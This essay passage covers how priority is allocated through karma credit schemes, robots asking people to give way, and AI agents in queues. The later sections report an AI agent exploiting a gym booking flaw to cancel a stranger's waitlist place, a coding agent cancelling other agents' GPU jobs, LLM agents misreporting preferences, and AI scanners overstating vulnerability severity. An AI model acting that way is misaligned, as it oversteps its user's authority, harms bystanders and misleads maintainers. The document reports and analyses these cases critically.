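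If players care only about today and pay each other directly, one player ends up with all the credits, and contests among the others are decided by chance. The common pot prevents this by returning some credits to everybody. With far-sighted players, the two payment rules worked about equally well.

### An experiment with 400 people

Real people might not bid so carefully. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) recruited 400 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play 50 rounds in groups of 20. Everyone started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. The winner of each contest scored points equal to her urgency that round and put the credits she bid into a common pot. Participants with more points earned more money.

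The researchers varied the distribution of urgency and the bids allowed. In half the groups, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the other half, it was 9 in a quarter of rounds and 1 in the rest, so the average was 3 in both. Half the groups could bid any number of their credits, and the others could bid only nothing or half their balance.

Nineteen of the 20 groups scored higher than the average they would have got from coin tosses, with results ranging from 0.9 percent below that average to 17.3 percent above it. Coin tosses are a sensible comparison because an "urgent" label that uses up no credits sorts people no better than a coin toss once everyone uses it. The median gain was 5.2 percent when high urgency was common and 9.1 percent when it was rare but severe, though that difference could be due to chance. Restricting the bids made no significant difference overall.

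With these payoffs, a planner who always picked the more urgent player would beat coin tosses by 33 percent in the first kind of group and by 50 percent in the second. The typical group achieved less than a fifth of that possible gain.

To see who benefited, Elokda and colleagues ranked participants by their gains and compared each tenth with the same tenth under simulated coin tosses. Nine of the ten did better with karma. The exception was the bottom tenth, mostly people who had stopped playing and for whom the software bid zero. Roughly a quarter of individual participants still scored below what they could expect from coin tosses, but actual coin tosses would have left even more people below their expected score through bad luck.

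Participants most often departed from the theory by bidding too much when urgency was low. Several of the best performers did this too, so its effect on a person's own score is unclear. Bidding too little when urgency was high was more clearly harmful, and most participants with negative gains had done it. The bottom tenth of participants bid about the same whether or not they were urgent. But those whose bids were on average within one credit of the theoretical bid still got nearly all the gain that the theory predicts, and those who were off by two got about half.

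A simpler budget might suit people better. Elokda and colleagues cite an experiment by Engelmann and Grimm (2012), who gave people 20 "urgent" tokens for 40 rounds and found that they came close to the best possible result. However, the organisers set the number of tokens knowing that participants would be urgent half the time. A clinic doesn't know how often its patients will be urgent, and it wouldn't need to know this to run a karma scheme.

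### Fairness to people who are rarely urgent

Always serving the most urgent person can be unfair even when everybody is honest. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of commuters who compete for a highway's priority lanes. Some have an urgency of 2 every morning. Others have an urgency of 9 one morning in eight and 1 on the rest, which also averages 2. If the most urgent commuters always get the lanes, those with a steady urgency of 2 never do, because enough others are more urgent on any given morning. If urgency means being late for work, this rule puts people who are always punctual at a disadvantage.

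Elokda and colleagues also doubt that an urgency of 9 means the same for one person as for another. They would compare each person's urgency only with her own urgency on other days. Someone who is seldom in a hurry should then go ahead when she is, because she asks less often and her urgency that day is further above its usual level.

They express this as maximising Nash welfare, the product of everyone's gains compared with having no access at all. If a commuter doubles all her urgency figures, the product doubles for every allocation, so the best allocation stays the same and she gains nothing. Elokda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the allocation that maximises this product is also an equilibrium of a karma scheme. When there is only one resource, each person's long-run share of it equals her share of the credits handed out, however often her need is urgent.

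In their 2022 simulations, Elokda and colleagues started with players who were highly urgent 10 percent of the time, then made a tenth of the population highly urgent half the time. Under an all-knowing planner, these frequently urgent players won 68 percent of their contests. With karma, they won only 44 percent, while the others won 51 percent. Everyone received the same number of credits, and the frequently urgent players probably spent more credits on each win because they bid high more often.

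This seems right for someone who habitually leaves home late, but not for someone with a chronic illness, and the credits don't show which is which. The 2025 scheme allows for unequal "access rights", which give some people, such as emergency caregivers, a larger share of the pot. Food banks in the United States already use a similar system to bid "shares" for donated food. Each day, the system redistributes the spent shares in proportion to how many clients each food bank serves. The food banks spend only a small part of their shares each day and save the rest for times when other donations are scarce.

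A clinic that gave chronically ill patients more credits would need a doctor to confirm who qualified, so it would again depend on credentials. It would also have to treat emergencies outside the scheme.

### Why not charge money?

Charging money also makes people think before they claim priority, and it works even for people who come only once, whereas karma requires them to keep coming back. But how much someone will pay depends on her wealth as well as her need. Elokda and colleagues note that Americans nicknamed toll-based express lanes "Lexus lanes" because they seemed built for the rich. New York argued about congestion pricing for decades before Manhattan introduced a peak toll of $9 in January 2025, down from the proposed $15. If drivers could sell their credits for cash, those who gave way would receive some money, but wealthier drivers would still go first more often.

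For a one-off decision, there may be no good alternative to money. Hylland proved in 1980 that when a decision has at least three possible outcomes, any rule without money that wastes nothing and never rewards lying amounts to letting people choose in a random order. Karma avoids this limit because it links each decision to later ones.

### Whether language models respond to the rules

An AI agent that ignored the rules' incentives would undermine any of these schemes. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, agents often gained by misreporting their preferences under the Boston mechanism. The paper also tested rules that reward honesty. Five agents running the same model, either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each ranked five places, such as jobs or schools. The table compares how often the agents ranked truthfully with how often people did in earlier experiments.

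| Rule | Can a false ranking help? | Agents truthful | People truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants choose in random order | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |

In deferred acceptance, a school doesn't finalise its offers until all applications are in, so applicants lose nothing by applying to their favourite first. The adjusted version gives some applicants places they like better, but a false ranking can occasionally help an applicant. Under the Boston mechanism, where a false ranking often helps, the agents were truthful far less often than under any of these rules. The comparison between agents and people for choosing in random order is rough, because the people had different instructions.

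So the agents were more honest than people when honesty was the best strategy, and they often misreported when it wasn't. But Gemini was truthful only about 70 to 90 percent of the time under top trading cycles, another rule that never rewards a false ranking. Agents were also somewhat less truthful when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries. A clinic therefore can't assume that every model will understand its rules.

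This is encouraging for karma, where no one has to state how urgent their need is. An agent that bids high for a routine check-up hasn't lied, and its user has fewer credits afterwards. But the agents in the matching study made one decision each, and saving credits for an emergency that may never come is a different task.

### One principal with many accounts

The karma models and the experiment assume that each account belongs to a different person. An AI agent could break that assumption by opening several accounts for the same user.

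Suppose 100 patients share a clinic's early appointments, and each receives 1 percent of the credits. One patient's agent opens nine extra accounts. She now controls ten of the 109 accounts, so her share rises to 9.2 percent and each other patient's falls to 0.92 percent. She doesn't need to transfer credits between accounts, because her agent can make each request from whichever account has the most. If every patient's agent did the same, the shares would be equal again, but there would be ten times as many accounts, and agents would be opening accounts to get ahead instead of claiming urgency.

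Starting credits make this worse, because an agent could spend them, abandon the account and open another. The clinic could start new accounts at zero, but then a genuine newcomer would have to wait before claiming any priority.

Who receives the winner's credits also matters. If they go to the loser, an agent can request appointments its user doesn't want, bid nothing and collect credits each time it loses. The researchers' cars couldn't do this because they met by chance. Putting the credits in a common pot shared by all accounts prevents this, since losing earns nothing extra, but even inactive accounts then receive credits. In the 2024 experiment, the balances of people who had stopped playing kept rising until they reached the maximum.

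The clinic could instead give each verified patient one balance, however many agents she uses, much as all of a researcher's agents at Ai2 would share one project's allocation. The clinic would have to check identities, which some patients may find intrusive. A healthy patient could still rent out her account, and priority would again go to people with money.

### How large a budget an agent should have

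If agents had budgets of their own, people who used them would get more priority than people who didn't. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients have an agent, and each agent receives as many credits as a person. A patient with an agent then controls two of the 140 equal budgets, or 1.43 percent of the credits, while a patient without one controls 0.71 percent. The simplest remedy is to have each agent spend its principal's credits instead of its own.

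An agent acting for an organisation needs a different rule, because one account may represent thousands of people. The food banks' rule of counting clients would work if somebody could check the count. Otherwise, organisations would have a reason to inflate it.

If claims of urgency used up the user's own credits, she would also have a reason to be honest with her agent. A user who can say "as soon as possible" without using credits has no reason to consider whether Thursday would do. She would have a reason to if the agent replied that the earlier slot would probably use 6 of her 9 credits. She could also set a limit for each errand, so that a misunderstanding didn't empty her account.

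Most patients visit a clinic too rarely to earn many credits by giving way. One solution is to let them use the same credits for several services. The 2025 paper proves that nobody in its model loses when two schemes merge, provided the merged scheme has an equilibrium, because people can give up some of what they value less to get more of what they value most. But Elokda and colleagues warn that poorer households might then accept colder homes in exchange for faster travel. A clinic would face a similar problem if patients spent their credits on gym classes and had none left when they fell ill.

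### Agents that bid better than people

The 2022 paper simulated a population in which half the players planned far ahead, with a *d* of 0.99, and half were short-sighted, with a *d* of 0.7. The far-sighted players bid slightly less, built up larger balances and won more often, although the gap was fairly small. Elokda and colleagues largely closed the gap by taxing balances and sharing out the proceeds equally. A player with 10 credits paid half a credit and a player with 20 paid 2.

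The gap between AI agents and people could be larger. Even the short-sighted players in that simulation made the best bids for how far ahead they looked, which many participants in the experiment did not. A company whose agents bid for thousands of users could also learn from the results the lowest bid likely to win, which someone who books two appointments a year can't do.

Changing the price rule would reduce this advantage. When winners pay what they bid, bidders benefit from guessing the lowest bid that would win. In the 2025 version of the scheme, every winner pays the lowest winning bid, so guessing matters much less. The operator could also bid for everyone. Patients would report how urgent their needs were, and the system would save or spend their credits as a far-sighted bidder would. Elokda and colleagues argue that honest reporting would then be close to each person's best strategy,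 under certain conditions and with enough participants.

However, some agents may bid worse than people. An agent that considers only the current errand is like the cars with a *d* of 0. It might spend its user's whole balance on a routine check-up unless its developer told it that the credits were worth saving.

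## Robots that ask people to give way

People waiting for an elevator have no credit balances that could settle who goes first, so a robot has to ask to go ahead of them. Franziska Babel and her colleagues have studied such requests in a series of experiments. In most of them, a robot and a person need the same space at the same time, and the person decides who gets it. These experiments are the most direct tests so far of how people respond when a machine claims priority.

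### Fifteen ways to ask someone to move

*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) reports two online experiments. In the first, 61 people, mostly students, watched short videos of three robots and a human cleaner, then imagined blocking a cleaner's way while stowing their luggage in a locker at a train station. In the second, 93 people imagined preparing food in their own kitchen 15 minutes before a party, when a robot needed to vacuum there. Each participant rated five of fifteen approaches and said whether they would move at once, move, finish their own task first, or refuse.

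At the station, the cleaning robot explained its request by saying, "Please clear the way, as I have to clean here." In other approaches, it said please and thanks without giving a reason, ordered people to "Step aside!", or threatened to call security. About 86 percent of participants said they would move without first finishing what they were doing when the robot thanked them or apologised. Only 41 percent said they would do so when it grew louder to draw other people's attention to them.

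Every approach except the command worked better than waiting silently. In the kitchen, neither the command nor a threat to go on strike worked better than the robot saying it would like to continue, and about a third of participants refused outright. Nine people wrote that they would switch off a robot that treated them rudely. Participants trusted the rude approaches less and found them more frightening. They accepted explanations and polite requests about as readily as a robot that just waited.

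Giving a reason helped compared with silence, but so did a polite request without a reason. The station explanation also included "please", so it is hard to tell what the reason added. In the kitchen, the robot explained that the floor would otherwise be dirty for the party. This is close to an urgency claim because it describes the harm from delay, but that harm would fall on the listener. It would be harder for a robot to persuade people to give up the elevator for somebody else's dinner.

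Only 20 to 32 people rated each approach on average, too few to rank the better ones. At the station, people were more willing to obey a rude cleaning robot if they thought it had power over the situation. But at home, people who thought the robot had more power were less willing to move, perhaps because they expected to be in charge of it.

*The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024) describes a later field study in which a real cleaning robot at a train station asked passers-by to step aside. Most people did not find this assertive behaviour appropriate or acceptable. The study was qualitative, so it is better evidence of what people thought than of how many would move.

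### A food delivery at the elevator

Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, tested a direct claim of urgency on 335 English speakers. The participants watched first-person videos in which they were short of time, carrying heavy shopping and living in a high-rise with one small elevator, which could hold either them or a humanoid delivery robot. Anyone who let the robot go first actually had to wait 30 seconds.

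In the first round, the robot said nothing. In the second, it said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!" Both versions continued, "I urgently have to deliver the food before it gets cold." Beforehand, some participants read that the robot would give priority to humans, and others read that it was programmed to be dominant and would not always do so. The robot then either waited or went first, regardless of what the participant had chosen. The table shows how many participants chose to let it go first.

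| What participants expected, and what the robot did | Polite group: silent robot | Polite group: after request | Command group: silent robot | Command group: after command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected it to wait, and it waited | 38% | 68% | 34% | 50% |
| Expected it to wait, but it went first | 34% | 62% | 34% | 56% |
| Expected it to go first, and it did | 48% | 83% | 40% | 65% |

Compliance was 16 to 35 percentage points higher when the robot spoke. But the robot always gave its reason when it spoke, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the urgency claim from the effect of asking at all. The silent round also always came first, so some of the increase may be due to participants getting used to the situation.

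Babel and colleagues compared matching groups and found no significant difference in compliance between the polite request and the command. But compliance with the polite request was higher in all three comparisons, averaging 71 percent against 57 percent for the command. About 168 people received each kind of request, which puts the standard error of that difference at roughly 5 points, so politeness probably did help. Participants also trusted the polite robot more and resented it less.

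Expectations may matter as much as wording. The polite robot did best, at 83 percent, among people who had read that it might not defer to them. But a robot that simply went first lost trust and acceptance. Some people expected the polite robot to wait and then saw it go first. Among them, those who had wanted the elevator reported more than twice as much resentment as those who had been willing to give it up.

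Participants said they would be more willing to give way to a human courier who behaved like the robot. In one group that heard the command, 76 percent would have let the human go first, compared with 56 percent for the robot. About as many would have let the human go first without being asked. This comparison between human and robot is weak because participants watched the robot but only imagined the human. An earlier elevator experiment, from 2022, also found that a polite request worked, while a command worked for a machine-like robot but not for a humanoid one.

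### Does it help to say the task is urgent?

The best evidence that urgency matters comes from studies in which the researchers, rather than the robot, told people about the tasks. In *Investigating Perceived Task Urgency as Justification for Dominant Robot Behaviour*, Boos, Sax and Reinhardt (2020) asked 129 people to rate and compare ten tasks that a robot might perform. The urgency of a task affected who people thought should go first. When the human's task and the robot's were equally urgent, people favoured the human more often. In a simulation that Babel and colleagues cite, people stepped aside for robots when told that the robots' tasks were urgent, even though this made them do worse at their own tasks.

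Unlike these participants, a passer-by who hears the claim of urgency from the robot has reason to doubt it, or will once enough robots make it. No robot in these experiments made a false claim that people later discovered, so the results show only how people treat a machine's claim before the machine has a reputation for exaggerating. The photocopier experiment has the same limitation.

One-off encounters are also weak evidence of how people respond to a robot they meet every day. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2022), in *It Will Not Take Long!*, followed people's responses to a household robot's requests over time, and the participants were still less willing to comply with the robot than with a human. In an experiment on conflicts between people and robots, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that people trusted the robot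 more when they had more control over the conflict, but that the robot's explanations had no significant effect on trust. Giving a reason may therefore help a robot more at first than later, while people's freedom to say no could matter for longer.

### The person the robot is working for

A delivery robot carries food for a customer, so a person who takes the elevator ahead of it makes that customer wait. *The Human Behind the Robot* asked 86 people from several countries whether they took this into account. The participants read about eleven conflicts with robots and self-driving cars and estimated how likely they would be to give way.

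The average ranged from 29 percent for an empty self-driving car competing for the same parking space to 83 percent for a robot already standing in line for food. When the car had passengers, people were 20 points more likely to give it the space. They were 14 points more likely to give way to a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels for attending remotely, when a user was connected. But the empty car might have been on its way to collect people, and Babel and colleagues conclude that people tend to overlook anyone they can't see.

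Some participants applied the ordinary rules of lines to the robot. One said he couldn't justify cutting in front of it, because it was picking up food for someone and had got there first. Another wrote, "The robot can wait. I am a human." A third would have felt "a little cheated" by a remote user who wasn't waiting in person. (The 83 percent is not quite comparable with the other figures, since participants had to accept a robot ahead of them instead of letting it past.)

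Treating each robot as its owner's equal would also let someone with ten robots hold ten places in line, a problem the researchers acknowledge. An allowance per owner would prevent this, as it would for patients with several accounts, but a bystander can't tell how many other robots an owner has sent out.

### One robot on two kinds of hospital ward

How busy people are also affects how they respond. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in Organizations*, observed staff at a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff in postpartum units, which care for mothers after birth, fitted the robot into their work and social life. Staff in medical units resisted it. They had little tolerance for interruptions, thought the robot was more trouble than benefit, and worked in crowded corridors where it kept running into obstacles.

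The robot TUG carried drugs between wards and announced its arrival aloud, but it couldn't tell whether somebody was on the phone. *How do people react to a robot colleague?* quotes a postnatal worker who called TUG "my buddy" and a nurse who threatened to kick it in the camera. Some staff did kick it. Another staff member complained that she stood aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on."

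TUG behaved the same way on every ward, so the difference came from the people and their work. Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?* notes that critical situations were less common on the postnatal unit, and that a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen. A minute's delay did more harm on the medical units. A robot that always goes ahead, or always interrupts, can't take that into account. *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that the manufacturer, Aethon, used the findings to improve the robot.

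Nurses in a Swedish hospital responded better to RobCab, a robot that carried blood samples. They first saw it as a potential obstacle, but Scienceline's *Artificial emotional intelligence* (2013) reports that it mostly gave them space and won them over. It also took over a chore they were glad to lose, so the way it moved around them may not fully explain why they accepted it.

More recent hospital robots have drawn similar complaints. MultiCare, a health system in Tacoma, Washington, introduced Moxi robots in 2023 to deliver supplies and lab samples. Each is five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds. By 2025 MultiCare had suspended the 14-robot programme. Nurses said the robots were annoying and "got in the way", and administrators said they didn't make financial sense, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, had aimed to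 build robots that were "socially intelligent" in busy hallways. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that the company raised more than $100 million and that Serve Robotics bought it in January 2026 for $29 million.

### On the sidewalk, the robot yields

Serve's main business is food delivery by robot. On American sidewalks, such robots often have no legal right to go ahead of pedestrians. Florida's section 316.2071 gives a delivery robot the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it "must yield the right-of-way to pedestrians on the sidewalk or crosswalk." Other states, including Texas, have similar rules. The duty to yield applies even when the robot is carrying something urgent, such as insulin.

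Under this rule, as under the law on ambulances, bystanders don't have to judge how urgent a trip is. But a delivery company gains no right of way by labelling its orders urgent, so nobody has to audit the label or punish its misuse.

The rule doesn't stop a robot from asking a pedestrian to step aside, so a robot could still claim urgency when it asks. The pedestrian is free to refuse, though, and the research on user control suggests that people will trust a robot more if they can refuse its requests.

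### What a fixed rule costs

One objection to having robots always give way is that a robot carrying urgent medicine must wait for a stroller. On a wide sidewalk, the wait is a few seconds. At a busy elevator or counter, where people keep arriving, the robot could wait a very long time, like the research jobs labelled NORMAL at Ai2.

In the earlier example of a line that is busy 80 percent of the time, customers spend an average of 50 minutes under first come, first served. If half of them were robots that always gave way, people would spend an average of 17 minutes and robots 83. The overall average stays at 50, so the rule moves 33 minutes of waiting from each person to each robot. That is an improvement as long as a minute of a person's time matters more than a minute's delay to the average delivery.

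Suppose a person's minute counts as 1, an ordinary delivery's as 0.2 and an urgent medicine's as 20. If *p* is the share of deliveries that are urgent, the rule does better than first come, first served when:

0.2 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* < 1

When more than about 4 percent of deliveries are urgent, the rule's harm to the few patients waiting for medicine outweighs the time it saves everyone else. Even below 4 percent, those patients are much worse off than they would be without the rule, and they have no way to say so.

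An exception for medicine would help them if it stayed narrow. A robot with the same rank as a person would spend around 17 minutes in that line instead of 83. But if companies could declare any delivery medical, they would have a reason to add aspirin to food orders to qualify. If every robot qualified, everyone would again spend 50 minutes in line.

Babel and colleagues suggest that medical delivery robots might have the same rights as emergency vehicles. If the robots were licensed, this would exclude food deliveries, but a licensed robot could still be carrying a routine refill. A hospital is better placed to make exceptions in its own corridors, because it knows what each robot is carrying and its own work suffers when a nurse has to wait. On a public sidewalk, a pharmacy with an urgent delivery can send a human courier, who doesn't have to give way to every pedestrian. That makes the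 fixed rule less dangerous than the stroller example suggests, though it also means robots will be least useful for the most urgent deliveries.

A rule that robots always yield to people is harder to defend when the robot stands in for someone who can't come in person. A disabled customer who sends a robot to a food line would always be served after people who can stand there themselves. *The Human Behind the Robot* found that people already tend to forget the person behind the machine, and the rule would make that oversight a policy. Her need for the robot may be easier to verify than her hurry on a given day, since a doctor or disability office could confirm the need once.

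A clinic could adopt the same rule for AI agents and put every patient who calls in person ahead of them. It would then have no reason to assess an agent's claims of urgency, but it would have to know which messages came from agents. A delivery robot is easy to recognize, but an email from an agent can look just like one from a patient. An agent, or a user who wanted the early appointment, would gain by hiding that software had written the request. The clinic can't easily check whether a person wrote a message, just as it can't easily check whether a request is urgent, although the company running the agent would know if its software wrote the message.

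## AI agents in human queues: a gym waiting list and software bug reports

In April 2026, an AI agent in Australia moved its user up a gym's waiting list without asking anybody. That year, the small team that maintains curl, a widely used program, received record numbers of AI-written reports of security flaws, each presented as needing attention ahead of other work. Neither case was an experiment, so cause and effect are harder to establish, but real people lost places or time in both.

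### How an agent moved its user up the list

ABC News in Australia first reported the gym story on August 10, 2026. Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, wanted a place in a Pilates class that often filled up. He asked an agent to get him one, using OpenClaw, a program that lets people give a language model tasks by chat message. Tidy (2026) reports for the BBC in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* that the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that Bird already used the agent for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings.

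The agent found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class that week, and he asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had cancelled the place of the person in first position, as a test, and that Bird was now third. Bird told it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the gym's software checked whether requests to book a class or join a waiting list came from the person they were for, but didn't check cancellations. The agent could therefore take a stranger off the list but couldn't put them back. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the end, and apparently nobody told them. Bird had the agent write to the software company about the flaw.

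Much of this depends on Bird's own account. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that he works for a company that sells AI products. He has deleted his blog post about the incident and declined a BBC interview. Accounts differ on whether the agent removed the stranger before or after Bird asked to move up. The Next Web puts the removal first. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an ABC passage that shows only that the agent reported the removal after Bird's question, which leaves the order unclear.

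Bird's share of the blame depends on whether he asked before the agent acted. If he asked first, he wanted something that the gym offered no legitimate way to get, which is how the security researcher Florian Roth reads the case. If the agent acted first, nobody had yet told it to overtake anyone. Bird says he never intended to cancel another person's place, and his attempt to reverse the cancellation supports that claim.

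### Taking priority without claiming it

The agent took the place because the booking system allowed it to. It didn't claim urgency or tell the gym that Bird needed the class more than the others did.

Rules requiring honest claims would therefore not have helped, because an agent that never lies could have done the same thing. This one openly told Bird what it had done. A karma scheme wouldn't have charged him any credits either, because the agent never made a bid.

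The gym's software needed an access check that refuses to cancel a place unless the request comes from staff or from the account that holds the place. The check works without information about how urgent anyone's need is, and it stops people as well as agents. A member with some technical skill could have cancelled strangers' places by hand, but few would look for a security flaw to get into a Pilates class. An agent may find one while trying different ways to complete a task.

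The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, published a statement the day after the ABC's report. ASD (2026) treats the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. It recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users, and that online services authenticate their users. The agent was probably logged in as Bird, so authentication alone would probably not have stopped it. The gym's software would also have needed to check what Bird's account was allowed to do.

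If asked, Bird would probably have refused to approve the cancellation, but a user who badly wanted the place might have approved it. Instructions to the agent also depend on the user. According to The Next Web, the TechRadar writer Graham Barlow now tells his agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible, but this protects strangers only from the agents of people who write such instructions.

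The gym could also have made the harm easier to repair by keeping a record of cancelled places so staff could restore them, and by notifying anyone whose place was cancelled. The person at the top of this waiting list didn't know about the cancellation, so they couldn't object.

AI agents can also take priority from one another without claiming it, by stopping a competitor's job. In a June 2026 post, a user described a coding agent that had cancelled two other agents' runs to free GPUs they all shared. This is only one user's account.

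When software acts on a claim automatically, claiming priority can be hard to distinguish from taking it. On Ai2's cluster, a job labelled HIGH could displace another without anyone considering whether it should. But Ai2 had chosen to make the label work that way, whereas the gym had never decided that members could remove each other.

An access check also doesn't settle who should go first. Once the gym fixes its software, an agent that wants a better place has to ask for one, and may say that its user can't wait. The gym then has the same problem as the clinic.

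### A severity label as an urgency claim

The curl project has had that problem for years. Its software transfers data over the internet and has about 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Anyone may report a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), and the maintainers normally handle these reports before anything else. They grade each confirmed vulnerability as LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL.

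A reporter who labels a bug "critical" is asking a few maintainers to put it ahead of other work. Calling a flaw a vulnerability also claims urgency, though less strongly, because an ordinary bug can wait. When the claim is false, the maintainers have less time for improvements that other contributors and users are waiting for.

For almost seven years, curl also paid people whose claims proved true. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the scheme, which began in April 2019, would stop on January 31, 2026. In a talk described in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), he said the rewards had ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and "that's why every report is labeled critical."

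"Every" is presumably an exaggeration, but the incentive is clear. Suppose a chatbot writes a report in a few minutes, and the report has a 1 in 25 chance of earning the smallest reward. The sender can expect $20 from it on average and loses nothing if the maintainers reject it, though the maintainers may lose hours checking it. In May 2025, curl received a convincing report of a flaw in its handling of HTTP/3, a newer web protocol. The report described a function that didn't exist and included fake output from a debugging tool. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

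### More reports, and better ones

Stenberg estimated in the talk that about one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability, but only one in 20 or 30 did by early 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the rate recovered after curl changed its reporting site in March. Nearly all reports now involved AI, but fabricated ones were no longer a problem, and 15 to 16 percent of reports proved to be vulnerabilities, roughly the same as in 2024.

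The table also includes two scans of curl's code by Anthropic's AI systems. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan by the Mythos model, which someone with access to the model ran for the project. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg) describes the other scan, by a service that scans important open-source software for free.

| Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
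|---|---|---|
| All reporters, before AI | about 1 in 6 | no figure |
| All reporters, early 2026 | 1 in 20 to 1 in 30 | no figure |
| All reporters, spring 2026 | 15–16% | about 43% |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 5 of 45 | 36 of 45 |

The 43 percent is an average for 2026 up to the autumn. It matters because a report of an ordinary bug is still useful, even though its author exaggerated the urgency.

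Better reports didn't reduce the pressure on the maintainers. In late May, Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. Using the percentages in the table, one report a day works out to about 5 vulnerabilities, 13 ordinary bugs and 12 reports that are neither each month. The label was about as reliable as in 2024, but the maintainers had four to five times as many false claims to reject and true ones to deal with.

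True claims can take more work than false ones, because for each vulnerability the maintainers write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. In April, Stenberg thought curl might publish about 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November, he said, the team had confirmed 81. He described the pressure as unlike anything in the project's history, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

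The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. They caught up on other work, took some time off and felt much better. No emergency came up, and none of curl's commercial users bought a support contract to get help during the break. But Stenberg said he couldn't yet know whether attackers had benefited.

If maintainers turn everyone away, they don't have to judge any claims of urgency, but they also delay the true ones. On September 15, curl received a report of its first HIGH-severity vulnerability in about three years. Under conditions that were difficult to meet, a malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and released the next version two weeks early. If the report had come in on July 1, it might have sat unread for a month.

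### Did the people or the models exaggerate?

Stenberg said in his talk that the problem was really humans, and much of what he described supports him. When curl asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, they admitted it in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Reporters could also tell a chatbot to make a flaw sound horrible. In its notice about the end of the bounty, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl blamed incentives to make up problems "in bad faith".

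Other senders meant well. Stenberg thinks many believed that ChatGPT would find a security flaw if asked, and that they ought to report it. Such a person could send a false claim without lying. A vague request also spared less scrupulous people from writing the falsehood themselves, as in the experiments on delegated dishonesty.

On February 4, Stenberg wrote that the early data suggested ending the bounty might not make much difference. Ending it should have helped quickly if money had been the main cause. A member of his audience worked on a project that had never paid for reports, and its reports had still risen by 600 percent.

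Better models and tools probably explain more of the improvement in March than the end of curl's bounty does. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and it's unlikely that they had all just ended a bounty. Ending the bounty may still have had a delayed effect, because curl had moved its reports to GitHub and then back to its old site, HackerOne, in those same weeks, and some people may have been slow to notice that the money was gone.

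Some reporters care about recognition as well as money. One wanted curl to give a minor flaw a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The flaw mattered only if a user connected to an address that the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The maintainers fixed it but refused the CVE, and in February 2026 the reporter appealed to MITRE, an organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June before it agreed with the refusal. A claimant can therefore keep taking up maintainers' time after they refuse a request. Security teams around the world would have had to deal with the entry if the maintainers had granted it.

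The two scans are the best evidence that models exaggerate on their own, because neither could earn a bounty and the curl project had agreed to both. The Mythos report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the maintainers agreed with one, which they rated LOW. Three of the others were limitations already described in curl's documentation.

OSS Scanner's results were similar. On November 5, it sent an automated email about 45 vulnerabilities, of which it graded 44 as LOW and one as MEDIUM. It had found a real problem in 41 cases, but the maintainers confirmed only five as vulnerabilities. They lowered the MEDIUM one to LOW, so the scanner had given the right grade in only four cases. Stenberg thought the reports were good but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities." In one case, the suggested fix would have created the flaw that the scanner reported.

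That last figure is a little unfair because curl had recently raised its requirements for a LOW severity rating, so the maintainers might have accepted some of these findings a year earlier. The scanner also listed 23 other findings as ordinary bugs, so it did make some distinction. Stenberg points out that people who report flaws often misjudge severity too.

The scanner exaggerated less than the bounty hunters. It didn't label anything HIGH or CRITICAL, and mostly presented ordinary bugs as minor vulnerabilities. This fits a rough pattern in which people seeking large rewards were responsible for the false "critical" labels, and models for much of the exaggeration at lower severity levels. But a single batch from one scanner is weak evidence for that pattern.

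Dishonesty isn't needed to explain the scanner's labels either. Like an ambulance dispatcher, a company that scans other people's code may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real emergency. But the maintainers are the ones who spend hours on false alarms, so the company has less reason than they do to set the threshold high enough.

### Making claims cost something

An access check solved the gym's problem because no member should be able to cancel someone else's place. The curl project can't shut out strangers, because one of them may have found a serious flaw. It needs a way to make false claims less attractive or easier to recognise.

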